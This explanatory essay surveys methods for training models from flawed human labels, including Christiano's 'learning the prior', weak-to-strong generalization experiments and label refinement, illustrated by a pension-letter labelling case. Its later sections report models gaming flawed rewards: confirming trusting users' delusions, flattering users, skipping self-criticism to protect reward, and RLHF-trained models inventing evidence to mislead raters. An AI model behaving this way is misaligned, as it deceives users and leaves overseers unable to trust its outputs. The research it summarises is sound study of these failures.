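Anyone who writes an error model by hand has to guess in advance which mistakes matter. The firm could instead have a computer search for ordinary-language explanations of the labels, and ask people how plausible each one is. Christiano proposed a scheme of this kind in *Learning the prior* (2020), hoping that people's sense of plausibility would be a better guide to new cases than a network's own prior.

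### Putting the lessons of the data into a text

Christiano's example is forecasting. D contains questions from the last few years with their outcomes, and D* contains questions about the coming years. If both sets are small, a person can study D and then answer D* without any machine learning. If D* is large, the person can answer a random sample of it, and a network can learn to predict how they would answer the rest. But D may contain billions of examples, too many for anyone to study. Christiano proposes putting the lessons of D into a text, Z, that a person can read. Z might be a few pages long and include assumptions about how trends continue and estimates of important quantities.

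The scheme finds and uses this text as follows:

1. People rate how plausible various candidate texts are on their face. These ratings give Prior(Z).
2. People assume that a text is true and predict the labels of individual cases. These predictions give P(y | x, Z), the probability of label *y* for case *x* if Z is true.
3. Networks learn to imitate the ratings and the predictions, so that a computer can score many more texts than people could.
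4. The computer searches for the text with the highest score.
5. People read the winning text and use it to label a random sample of D*. Another network learns from these labels and labels the rest of D*.

The score in step 4 is

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

where the sum covers every case in D. Like the two-part code, this is Bayes' rule in logarithms, but here people's doubts count against a text instead of its length. Adding up the cases one by one assumes that once Z is fixed, the label of one case doesn't help to predict another, so people never have to think about more than one case at a time.

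Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, gives a simpler account in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*. The name refers to the final network, which imitates how people generalise. Barnes thinks it is unreasonable to ask people for exact probabilities and would instead have them compare two texts or two answers, much as Ziegler and colleagues did. The networks in step 3 also need retraining during the search, because texts found later may differ from the ones people rated first.

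### Huskies on snow

In Barnes's example, people want to sort photographs of dogs by breed but don't know all the breeds. Every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow, but some huskies in the photographs they need to label are on grass. A network could learn to answer "husky" whenever the bottom half of the picture is mostly white. That rule fits the labelled photographs perfectly, and the network's own prior probably doesn't count against it. But people find the rule absurd, even if they have never seen a husky.

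The search would compare this rule with a text such as "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf". If both texts predict the labels equally well, the search picks the one people rate higher, which is the description of the husky. People then read it, look at a husky on grass and give the right label.

Better predictions can outweigh the ratings. Suppose people consider the wolf description 1,000 times as plausible as the snow rule, an advantage of about 10 bits. In some photographs of huskies, a person using the description can't tell the dog from a similar breed and gives "husky" a probability of 50%, while the snow rule is certain and correct. Each of these photographs lowers the description's score by one bit relative to the snow rule, so ten of them cancel its advantage. The search would then need a better description, perhaps one that mentions the ears. People's ratings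 therefore exclude an absurd rule only if some sensible text fits almost as well.

In ordinary training, a network that has seen huskies only on snow has to generalize to huskies on grass without human help. In Christiano's scheme, people make that generalization instead, using Z to label a random sample of the target photographs that includes huskies on grass. The final network trains on this sample and then labels other photographs from the same pool, which networks usually do well. Developers can also hold out part of the sample to measure how often the network agrees with people who have read Z.

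### Applying the scheme to the pension letters

The labels in these examples record facts, such as a dog's breed, while the firm's labels record judgements, 300 of which are mistaken. Neither Christiano nor Barnes works through a case like this, so what follows is an extension of their scheme.

Suppose first that the people who predict the labels read the letters carefully and aren't swayed by tone. The table compares three texts they might use. The last two columns show how often people's answers about the target pairs would match the labeller's reflective judgements, depending on what the firm asks them.

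| What the text claims | Labels it predicts correctly | Target matches if asked "Which letter would the labeller mark?" | Target matches if asked "Which letter is better?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labeller marks the better letter | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| The labeller marks the better letter, but overrates a confident tone | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| A confident tone makes a letter better, and the labeller marks the better letter | 100% | 60% | 60% |

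The first text loses because encoding the labels with it takes 1,944 bits, even if its readers allow for mistakes in 3% of pairs. No reasonable plausibility rating could make up for that. The second and third texts both predict every label, so they stay tied however many labels the firm adds, and people's plausibility ratings decide between them. The second text wins if people think it 20 times as plausible that the labeller overrates confidence as that confidence improves pension advice.

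Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, so the firm still needs a normative assumption, but it now makes that assumption by choosing between two sentences that people can read and argue about. Choosing carefully also takes relatively little time. If the search produces 20 leading texts and somebody spends five hours thinking about each, that takes 100 hours, compared with 50,000 hours for reflective labels on all 10,000 pairs.

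Choosing the right text isn't enough, because in the scheme Christiano describes, people use Z to predict labels in both the search and the last step. Someone who believes the second text would often predict that the labeller will mark the more confident letter even though it is worse. A network trained on these predictions would be an imitative model, and probably a very accurate one. The firm should instead ask people which letter is better, given that the labeller overrates a confident tone.

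The firm could keep the two questions apart by dividing Z into W, which describes what makes a letter better, and E, which describes how the labels depart from that. During the search, people would predict labels from both parts, so the score would use P(y | x, W, E). For the target letters, they would judge by W alone and treat E as a warning about errors in the labels. The second text puts the claim about tone in E, and the third puts it in W.

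Warning the labeller may not correct the weakness. If the original labeller judges the target letters and is still fooled by half of the misleading ones, 20% of the new labels will be wrong, and the final network will learn that pattern of errors too. The labeller therefore also needs either enough time and information or letters rewritten in the same tone. At five hours a pair, 1,000 target pairs would take 5,000 hours.

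The people who predict labels during the search may share the labeller's weakness. If they work quickly from the first text, they will pick whichever letter seems better to them and predict all 10,000 labels correctly, including the mistaken ones. The first text would then fit the labels perfectly, and people would probably find it the most plausible of the three. It would be chosen even though it doesn't mention tone, because its readers already have the bias. They would then judge the target letters with the same bias. So the firm needs careful readers during the search too, at least for a sample of pairs large enough to include some mistakes.

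The firm may not need the search. Christiano designed the scheme for cases where D contains lessons that people don't know, but the labeller already knows most of what the quick labels contain, which is their own preferences. If the labeller can judge a target pair well after a day's thought, the firm can collect reflective labels for a random sample of target pairs and train on those. A text would add more if D also recorded how thousands of past clients had fared, or if the labeller had no idea how much tone affected them. A text could not supply missing facts about a new kind of fund if D contained nothing relevant to them.

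### When a few pages are not enough

Even at forecasting, someone given a few pages of background won't do as well as someone who has practised on D for years, and an ordinary network trained on D may do better than both. If the scheme predicts less accurately than that network, developers have a reason not to use the scheme. Christiano therefore wants Z to contain as much as a network could learn, perhaps a whole library.

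It is also hard to search through possible texts. In ordinary training, a computer can calculate how a small change to each of a network's numbers would affect the loss, but it can't do the same for words. Christiano and Barnes both suggest having people propose texts, or changes to a text, and training a network to imitate them. The computer would then search among the network's proposals.

Some knowledge is hard to put into words at any length. Most people learn to recognise a breed more easily from pictures than from a description, so Z could include diagrams. Diagrams help here because people are good at recognising things by sight. Barnes finds it much less clear how to help a person understand instructions about how proteins fold.

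*Imitative Generalisation* suggests that Z could be a neural network with written notes on what its parts do. A note might say that neuron 327 detects dog ears. A blind person could then identify a husky from the detectors that respond, without going through the picture pixel by pixel. But a false note, such as one that called the snow detector a husky detector, could fit the labelled photographs just as well. Barnes hopes that people's ratings would catch this, since anyone who saw snow set off the "husky detector" without ears or a tail would find the note implausible. For the pension letters, people could similarly reject a "good advice" detector that responded to the word "certainly" and ignored the tax figures. Nobody yet knows what notes would let a person understand a large network well enough to check all of it this way.

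If Z is too long for anyone to read, Christiano suggests using debate or *amplification*. In debate, two debaters could argue about what Z implies for one target case, quoting only the relevant passages. In amplification, a person answers a question with help from models that have learned to answer simpler ones. Christiano at first imagined a Z of perhaps trillions of words, which another network would produce piece by piece on request. A year later he had moved away from this idea and expected that Z would have to reflect the structure of an ordinarily trained network.

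### Rating a text that nobody can read

*Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that a huge Z is easier to use than to rate. To judge one dog, a person needs only the passages about similar dogs, but rating Z requires estimating Prior(Z), the probability that everything in Z is true. If Z made 1,000 independent claims, each 99% likely, the chance that all of them were true would be about 1 in 23,000. Rival texts would also have low probabilities, so the small number isn't a problem in itself. But the claims usually aren't independent, and people have to judge how they depend on one another.

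*Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with four sentences that describe a husky in slightly different words and a fifth that says tomatoes are usually red. Suppose each sentence has a 90% chance of being true. The first four are almost always all true or all false, so the chance that all five are true is about 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Treating all five as independent would give 0.9⁵, or 59%. A network that writes sentences can also move from the husky to the tomato through many small changes, so there is no natural place to divide the sentences into separate groups.

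People usually consider a few statements at a time. Irving therefore speculates that the probability of the whole text might follow from the probabilities of small groups of statements. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this can't be literally true. Suppose three statements about one roll are that it is 1 or 2, that it is 1 or 3, and that it is 1 or 4. Any two are true together a quarter of the time, and so are all three. If the last statement becomes "it is 2 or 3", any two are still true together a quarter of the time, but all three never are. A dishonest debater could use the probabilities of pairs to argue for the wrong probability of the whole text.

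Shah thinks ordinary debate might still work. If one debater puts the probability of Z at 10⁻³⁰ and the other at 10⁻²⁴, they can split the text in half, pick a half they disagree about, and repeat until they reach a single sentence. But that sentence's probability depends on everything else in Z. Irving replies that neither he nor Shah knows what a debate about that would look like, or whether a person could judge it. He hopes an approximate version of his assumption, with a safety margin, would be enough, but he isn't sure the scheme works.

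He also sees a benefit in rating Z as a whole. To defend a stimulus, an AI might tell one person that supply responds strongly to prices, and to defend a higher minimum wage, it might tell another that supply hardly responds. Neither conversation contains a contradiction, but a single Z that had to support both claims would get a low rating. Hubinger suggests getting some of this benefit in an ordinary debate by letting a debater point out what the opponent would have said about a different question.

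### Rare failures and poor ratings

A random sample of the target set can miss rare failures. In the comments on *Learning the prior*, a reader imagines a system that has learned from N human answers, will answer 10N more questions from the same pool, and gives a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) each time. If N is 1,000, the chance of such an answer during training is about 10%, but the chance of at least one in use is about 63%. Christiano accepts that sampling guarantees only good average quality, and he would add a form of adversarial training, a deliberate search for inputs that make the system fail. He adds that his scheme at least gives developers the knowledge to recognise a bad answer when they find one.

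The pool may also change. Christiano expects image classifiers trained by this method to remain vulnerable to pictures altered to fool them. The firm's drafting system would keep changing the letters, so the firm would have to keep sampling new ones and having people judge them.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that the scheme does little to address Christiano's other worry, that a network might predict well only while doing so serves a goal of its own.

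Finally, people may be poor judges of plausibility. They often go wrong even about simple statements, which is one reason for doing science. A defender of the scheme can reply that if people came to believe, with enough help, that a network's prior was better than theirs, they could adopt it. That is a good answer for weaknesses people know about, but not for those they can't see, and the pension labeller's may be one of these. Someone who trusts confident letters may also trust a confidently written Z. Suppose a careful reader would find the second text in the table 20 times as plausible as the third. If assured wording made the third seem 50 times as plausible as it should, the third would win. The search would tend to find such wordings because it selects for texts that people rate highly. The firm could rewrite the leading texts in the same plain style before anyone chose between them.

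### Readable principles and readable prompts

Nobody appears to have published a full implementation of Christiano's scheme. Barnes calls it "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and said in an interview that the researchers had a direction that looked right but nothing in mind that seemed likely to work. Later projects have tried some parts of the scheme, mostly using language models instead of people.

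*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) searches for a short list of principles, called a constitution, that explains a set of preference labels. A language model proposes principles, and the method groups similar ones, keeps one from each group, then tests these and removes those that do badly. A constitution's score is the percentage of the original labels that a language model reproduces when following it. This resembles the second part of Christiano's score, but the method has no counterpart to Prior(Z), since nobody rates the principles for plausibility during the search.

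On the pension labels, this score would favour the imitative model, as the training loss does. But people can read and edit the resulting principles, and the method's developers suggest using them to look for annotators' biases. If one principle was to prefer the more confident letter, the firm could delete it, but would first have to decide whether that preference was a mistake, which the quick labels can't show.

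A list of principles also leaves open what to do when they conflict, for example when one favours accurate letters and another favours confident ones. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, kept the principles fixed and compared two ways of applying them. In one, a language model judged each pair using the whole list. The other took a majority vote across the principles. The two methods agreed only 73% of the time. Clifford and colleagues conclude that researchers should evaluate a constitution together with whatever applies it. For the firm, a disagreement of 27% would be much larger than the 3% of labels it is worried about. In Christiano's scheme, people apply the text in the last step, so they settle whatever it leaves open by weighing the claims themselves, which they may do well or badly.

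In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, a project from a 2025 research programme, Caleb Biddulph and colleagues test whether a readable text can expose bad behaviour that the training signal rewards. They improve only a language model's written instructions and leave its internal numbers unchanged. The model tries many examples, then a second model sees the results and their rewards and rewrites the instructions. The researchers repeat this process, keeping the best versions. They use three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, the reward favours agreeing with a user's delusions, but only if the user has a history of trusting AI advice without question.

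The winning instructions for that task told the model to check the user's history, confirm the beliefs of trusting users and correct those of sceptical ones. Across the three tasks, instructions that led the model to exploit the flaw frequently usually described the exploit openly. Models that learned the same behaviour through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. When another language model deleted the objectionable passages from the instructions, the flawed reward generally fell and performance on what the researchers wanted improved. This is encouraging for the idea that people could inspect Z and remove what they disown, although the researchers had planted the flaws and knew what to look for.

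The project also met some of the expected difficulties. In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, perhaps because some strategies are hard to put into words. Deleting the main description of a bad strategy sometimes left traces that still encouraged it. For example, advice to use words like "Quantum" tended to make the model confirm users' beliefs.

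Another limitation is that the instructions may not mention a bad habit the model already has. In an early version of one task, the model was supposed to criticise its own work, but criticism could lower its reward. The model often wrote no criticism even before the search began, so the search didn't need to add an instruction against it. The firm could have the same problem. If a language model already preferred confident letters, it might reproduce the labeller's mistakes when instructed only to pick the better letter, and anyone who read the instructions would find nothing to delete.

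## What trained models have done with flawed labels

The firm most wants to know whether a model trained on its labels will judge letters better than the labeller does. In most experiments, a weaker model stands in for the person, and the researchers know the right answers. Models trained on the weaker model's labels usually outperform it, though by much less when they learn which answers people prefer. Evidence from training on real people's approval is less encouraging.

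### Weak models as teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set the pattern for this work. They used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing to pretrain as the smallest. They trained a small teacher on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger student on those labels. To find out how well the larger model could have done, they also trained a copy of it on correct labels. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*,

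(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where each term is a model's accuracy and the ceiling is the copy trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copies its teacher perfectly recovers none of it.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Often over 50% for the largest students | A term that rewards confidence |
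| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some closely matched pairs | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than its teacher |
| Which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the answers |

The third task most resembles the firm's, and it gave the weakest result. Burns and colleagues say the reason is an open question. The "correct" labels for this task were human raters' choices, so a student that recovered the whole gap would predict those choices as accurately as the larger model can, including any bias the raters had toward a confident tone. That would make it a better imitative model, which isn't what the firm wants.

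### How far students copy mistakes

A student that is always right agrees with its teacher exactly as often as the teacher is right. If the teacher is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must be copying some mistakes. Burns and colleagues often found that students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right.

Longer training could make the student copy more of the teacher's mistakes. On the preference task, when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. On the language benchmarks, stopping when the student was most accurate on correct labels recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than stopping when it looked best by the teacher's labels. Finding the best stopping point requires correct labels,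 so the 10 points measure how much was lost by choosing it with flawed held-out labels.

Larger student models copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may have trouble fitting the errors of a smaller one, at least with limited data.

They reduced the copying further by mixing the student's own answer into the label it trains on:

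training target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own answer,

where α is usually 0.5 and the student's answer counts as either 0 or 1. Suppose the teacher gives a 70% chance that the surer letter is better, and the student leans towards the other letter. The target becomes 0.35, so training now favours the student's choice. If the teacher is certain, the target is 0.5 and favours neither letter. The pension labeller only marks a letter, without any degree of doubt, so with α at 0.5 the method could cancel a mistaken label but not reverse it.

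For the smallest teacher and the largest student, this change raised the median recovery on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made results slightly worse for smaller students and on some datasets. It also strengthens the student's existing tendencies, which would include any preference for confident advice learned from its pretraining text.

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter model teaching an 8-billion-parameter one. The student beat the teacher on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence term helped on 16 of them, but the average benefit was small and could have been due to chance (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). Burns and colleagues had also seen little effect at about this scale. EleutherAI also tried having the student relabel its training data and training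 a fresh copy on the new labels, and, separately, dropping the tenth of the labels that looked most doubtful. Neither method helped consistently.

### Why human mistakes may be easier to copy

Burns and colleagues say their results may be too optimistic, partly because their students had no earlier training in imitating small models. A language model spends most of its training predicting what people write, so it may learn a person's mistakes much more readily than a small model's. In early tests with other kinds of error, students recovered more of the gap when the errors were hard to imitate. The labeller's tendency to favour a confident tone is probably easy to imitate.

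The second reason is that pretraining text may already contain the kind of answers the researchers wanted. Internet forums, for instance, include simple science questions with good answers. A student can then do well by recalling what competent people wrote. Future models may have abilities that no text demonstrates, and those could be harder to bring out with weak labels.

Burns and colleagues tested this second worry with a student that had learned from images without labels. The flawed labels came from AlexNet, an old image classifier. The student still did much better than AlexNet, so leaked answers can't be the whole explanation. Some leakage would help the pension firm with ordinary letters, but not with a new kind of fund.

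### Deciding which labels to learn from

Later work tries to keep the teacher's mistakes out of the training data. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to estimate the chance that a teacher's answer is right from the teacher's internal state at the end of the answer. The network learns this on one general-knowledge test with known answers, then selects the most trustworthy labels on other multiple-choice tests. In one comparison, the teacher had 1 billion parameters and scored 43.1%, and the student had 13 billion parameters.

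| What the student trained on | Accuracy | Gap recovered, counting from the untrained student | Gap recovered, counting from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 73.8% | 0% | 81% |
| A random selection of the teacher's labels | 74.7% | 12% | 83% |
| The most trusted labels | 80.9% | 96% | 99% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure gains from the untrained student's performance, while the last column uses Burns and colleagues' measure. By the latter measure, a student that had learned nothing would recover 81% of the gap. A high figure can therefore mostly reflect what a student could do before it saw any labels.

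The trusted labels were about as good for training as correct ones in five of the eight pairings of teacher and student, significantly better in one and worse in two. The choice of labels mattered less on competition mathematics, where an 8-billion-parameter student improved from 18.9% to 26.0% with randomly chosen weak labels, 26.6% with trusted ones and 27.4% with correct ones. The trust scores also became less reliable when the format of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

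The firm can't read its labeller's internal state, but it could use a sample of reflective labels to train a similar filter on the letters themselves. The filter would learn to mark labels that favour the more confidently worded letter as unreliable. If the firm removed those labels, the reflective and imitative models would fit the remaining ones equally well, as before.

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) use the teacher's labels only where the student seems to need them. A classifier estimates the chance that the student knows the answer to a question. Above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Below that, it trains on the teacher's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. With the small model GPT-2 as the teacher and a 14-billion-parameter student, the three methods recovered these shares of the gap:

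| Test | Teacher's labels only | With the confidence term | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| Commonsense reading questions | 21% | 27% | 35% |

The negative figure means the confidence term left the student less accurate than its teacher. The selective method did better on all three tests, but it relies on the idea that the student may have the right answer. A language model may well get the tax rule in a pension letter right. It is less likely to be right about how this particular labeller weighs security against growth, and its own answer would replace the labeller's preference with some average one.

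A firm with several labellers could also choose whose labels to train on. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best teacher, because a student inherits only the errors it can represent. Suppose labeller A has a squared error of 9 from tone and 1 from misreading tax rules, while labeller B has 1 from tone and 4 from tax. B is more accurate, because its total error is 5, against 10 for A. But a student that can't detect tone inherits an error of 1 from A and 4 from B, so it should learn from A. Any capable language model can detect tone, so it would do better with B.

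Li and Cai also show that, in general, no amount of unlabelled data is enough to determine the best weighting of the supervisors. They construct two situations in which the supervisors give identical answers but the best weighting differs. A modest number of correct labels can resolve this, because how many are needed depends on the number of supervisors and not on the size of the student. Their results are mathematical and cover students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, which excludes ordinary training of a whole language model.

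Some recent successes don't test learning from flawed labels. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker teacher's past training to decide which parts of a student's update to strengthen. The students reached the teacher's level with 33% to 67% fewer updates than ordinary reinforcement learning needed, and then outperformed the teacher. But the updates came from programs that checked each answer, and the firm has no such programs for its recommendations.

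The experiments also differ in how they used correct labels, and in how easily the student could have learned to predict its teacher.

| Work | Teacher's mistakes | Could the student have modelled the teacher? | Where correct labels came in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Systematic, from lack of ability | Partly, and students did copy some mistakes | Training the teacher, and checking methods during development, with GPT-4 and about half the language tasks held back |
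| EleutherAI | Systematic, from lack of ability | Probably in part | Training the teacher and the final test, while the teacher's labels decided when to stop |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | Systematic, but mostly filtered out | Less easily, since few mistakes remained in some tasks | Training the trust function on other datasets |
| Lang and colleagues | Systematic, and partly replaced | Probably in part | Training the teacher, and training the classifier on other datasets |
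| Park and colleagues | Systematic, from limited capacity | Yes, but copying earned no reward | Every training update |

None of these methods worked without some correct labels. This matters less when another dataset can supply them, as with the trust function. For preferences, that dataset would have to contain labels of what people want on reflection.

### Labels from people in a hurry

Some of the labels in Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt's *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (2025) came from people with too little time, so the study is closer to the pension example. They study the usual two stages of training a chatbot, in which the model first imitates example answers and then learns from comparisons between answers. For the second stage they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that doesn't need a separate reward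 model.

The first experiments used small models as supervisors, on maths problems, database queries and instructions that included unsafe requests. The first stage of training, imitation, worked fairly well. Models that imitated a supervisor's flawed examples became more accurate than the supervisor, though much less accurate than models that imitated correct examples. The second stage, which used DPO to train on comparisons, added little or nothing and sometimes did harm. DPO penalises the model for moving far from the first-stage model. When the penalty was weak, the model exploited mistakes in the comparisons, and when it was strong, the model couldn't change enough to correct the errors it had learned in the first stage.

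Ye and colleagues therefore used the comparisons to repair the example answers. They split the examples in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model write new answers for the other half. The supervisor compared each new answer with the old one. The researchers replaced up to 15% of the old answers with new ones the supervisor preferred, trained a new model from scratch on the result, and repeated the process. This did better than DPO in all four settings with small-model supervisors. Performance fell when they replaced answers without using the supervisor's comparisons, so those comparisons helped even though they were unreliable.

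In the test with people, workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and 30 to 60 seconds to make each comparison. One worker explained a "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a kind of unmapped woodland. A participant later replaced this with a model's correct explanation. Over two rounds with a 70-billion-parameter model, the repaired examples again led to more improvement than DPO, which levelled off.

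Ye and colleagues expect mistakes like these to be systematic, and a large model could learn to write like someone in a hurry. They used correct answers to train the small-model supervisors and to compare strengths of the DPO penalty. They caution that time pressure may not produce the mistakes people make on tasks beyond their ability, and that their workers seem to have found the comparisons fairly easy. The language model GPT-4o judged the final answers, so the measured improvement depends partly on which kinds of answers it rates highly.

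They also say that the examples will improve as long as the supervisor picks the better answer more than half the time. But the examples can get worse if the supervisor's mistakes tend to favour the same kind of answer. Suppose the model offers the pension labeller 100 rewritten letters that all sound surer than the originals, of which 20 are better and 80 are worse. The labeller accepts the 20 better ones but, misled by tone, also accepts 40 of the worse ones. The labeller has judged 60 of the 100 letters correctly, but the firm has replaced 40 letters with worse ones and only 20 with better ones.

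### Looking inside the student for the right answer

Developers may be able to do without people's labels if those labels mislead a model. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) have a pretrained model search for a set of labels that don't contradict each other, where each label is easy for the model to predict from the others. They then train the model on those labels. On their tests of truthfulness and mathematical checking, this matched training on correct labels and did better than training on labels from paid annotators.

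With this method, the model has no flawed supervisor to imitate, but it still has whatever errors it absorbed from human text. Wen, Ankner and colleagues point out that the method can bring out only concepts that already stand out to the model, which excludes a person's private taste. Because it searches for consistent labels, the method also can't distinguish a ranking by quality from a ranking by quality plus a bonus for confidence.

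An earlier label-free method did less well in a harder test. It looks for a signal of truth inside the model, using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. On the 15 hardest changes of task that Clymer and colleagues tested, it did no better on average than ordinary fine-tuning.

Developers can also use a few correct labels to find an answer that the model represents but doesn't give. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the question and to answer correctly otherwise. They fitted simple formulas, called *linear probes*, to the models' internal activity on questions without Bob. On questions with Bob, the best probe recovered 89% of the difference between the models' truthful and untruthful performance, so the models still represented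 the right answers after learning to give wrong ones.

This case is easier than the firm's because the name Bob marked exactly when the models should err, and they still had to keep the right answer available for questions without it. Burns and colleagues report a related result without a cue. Probes fitted with correct labels to an ordinary pretrained model averaged 72% accuracy on a selection of language tasks. When the researchers first trained the model on a weak teacher's labels, the same kind of probe reached 78%, against 82% for a model trained fully on correct labels. Training on flawed labels had made the right answer easier for a probe to find, although the model's own output was less accurate than the probe's.

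A firm that can afford a few hundred reflective labels could apply this by training on the 10,000 quick labels first, then using the reflective ones to fit a probe. But the teachers in that experiment weren't people, and the firm's probe would have to separate quality from tone on letters where the labeller had confused them.

### Reward models with human misconceptions

A model can learn human mistakes even when its labels contain very few. Clymer and colleagues tested reward models trained on pairs of answers in which one was plainly better. On new kinds of question, the models still often preferred answers that repeated common misconceptions or made the mistakes people make on trick questions. They also favoured an accurate, helpful answer when the instruction asked for an inaccurate one.

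To measure how far the models favoured ordinary internet text, Clymer and colleagues compared them with a rule that picks whichever answer a pretrained language model predicts better. Their main reward model judged 66% of the test cases correctly on average but agreed with this rule on 70%, so its judgements matched a preference for ordinary text more closely than they matched instruction-following. They doubt that the model had merely learned the rule from its training examples, because its mistakes overlapped with the rule's only slightly more when the rule worked well on those examples.

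Clymer and colleagues found that larger models did better on unfamiliar subjects but not on the tests that separate following an instruction from sounding like a person. This is a reason not to rely on scale, although the models all had between 3 and 30 billion parameters. They also tried seven ways of adapting a model, and even the best scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15 hardest changes of task. They had chosen those 15 partly because ordinary training failed on them, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often such failures occur in general.

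If the firm kept only the labels it was sure about, the network's prior would determine the choice, and in these models the prior favoured what people usually say.

### What training on approval rewards

Real raters favour agreement as well as the assertiveness that Hosking and colleagues found. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. People, and the reward models trained on their choices, sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed a user's mistake to a correct one. This error is systematic and easy for a model to learn, because the user's opinion is usually in the conversation.

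The problem appears to persist. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants were more willing to reuse a model that flattered them, and they rated its answers as better, so training on those ratings would reward flattery.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signals that kept this behaviour in check. The usual evaluations looked good and users in a trial liked the update, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The case doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward, since OpenAI changed several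 things at once, but users' approval predictably failed to reveal the problem.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), reports the most direct experiment. They trained language models with a standard form of RLHF on questions about long passages and on programming problems. People then had three to ten minutes per case to judge whether the models' answers were correct. Training made the models better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that they accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and by 18 for the programs.

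Although nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, on the reading questions they learned to invent or select evidence and to argue consistently for a wrong answer. Their programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones still passed the simple tests that people tried. The raters' mistakes were therefore systematic enough for the models to learn to exploit them. The effect was measured using correct answers, and a developer who had only the raters' verdicts would have seen an improvement.

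Wen, Zhong and colleagues also tried a probe that detects deception that developers had planted in models. It didn't work on their own models, so a probe that finds a planted mistake may miss one that a model learned from its raters.
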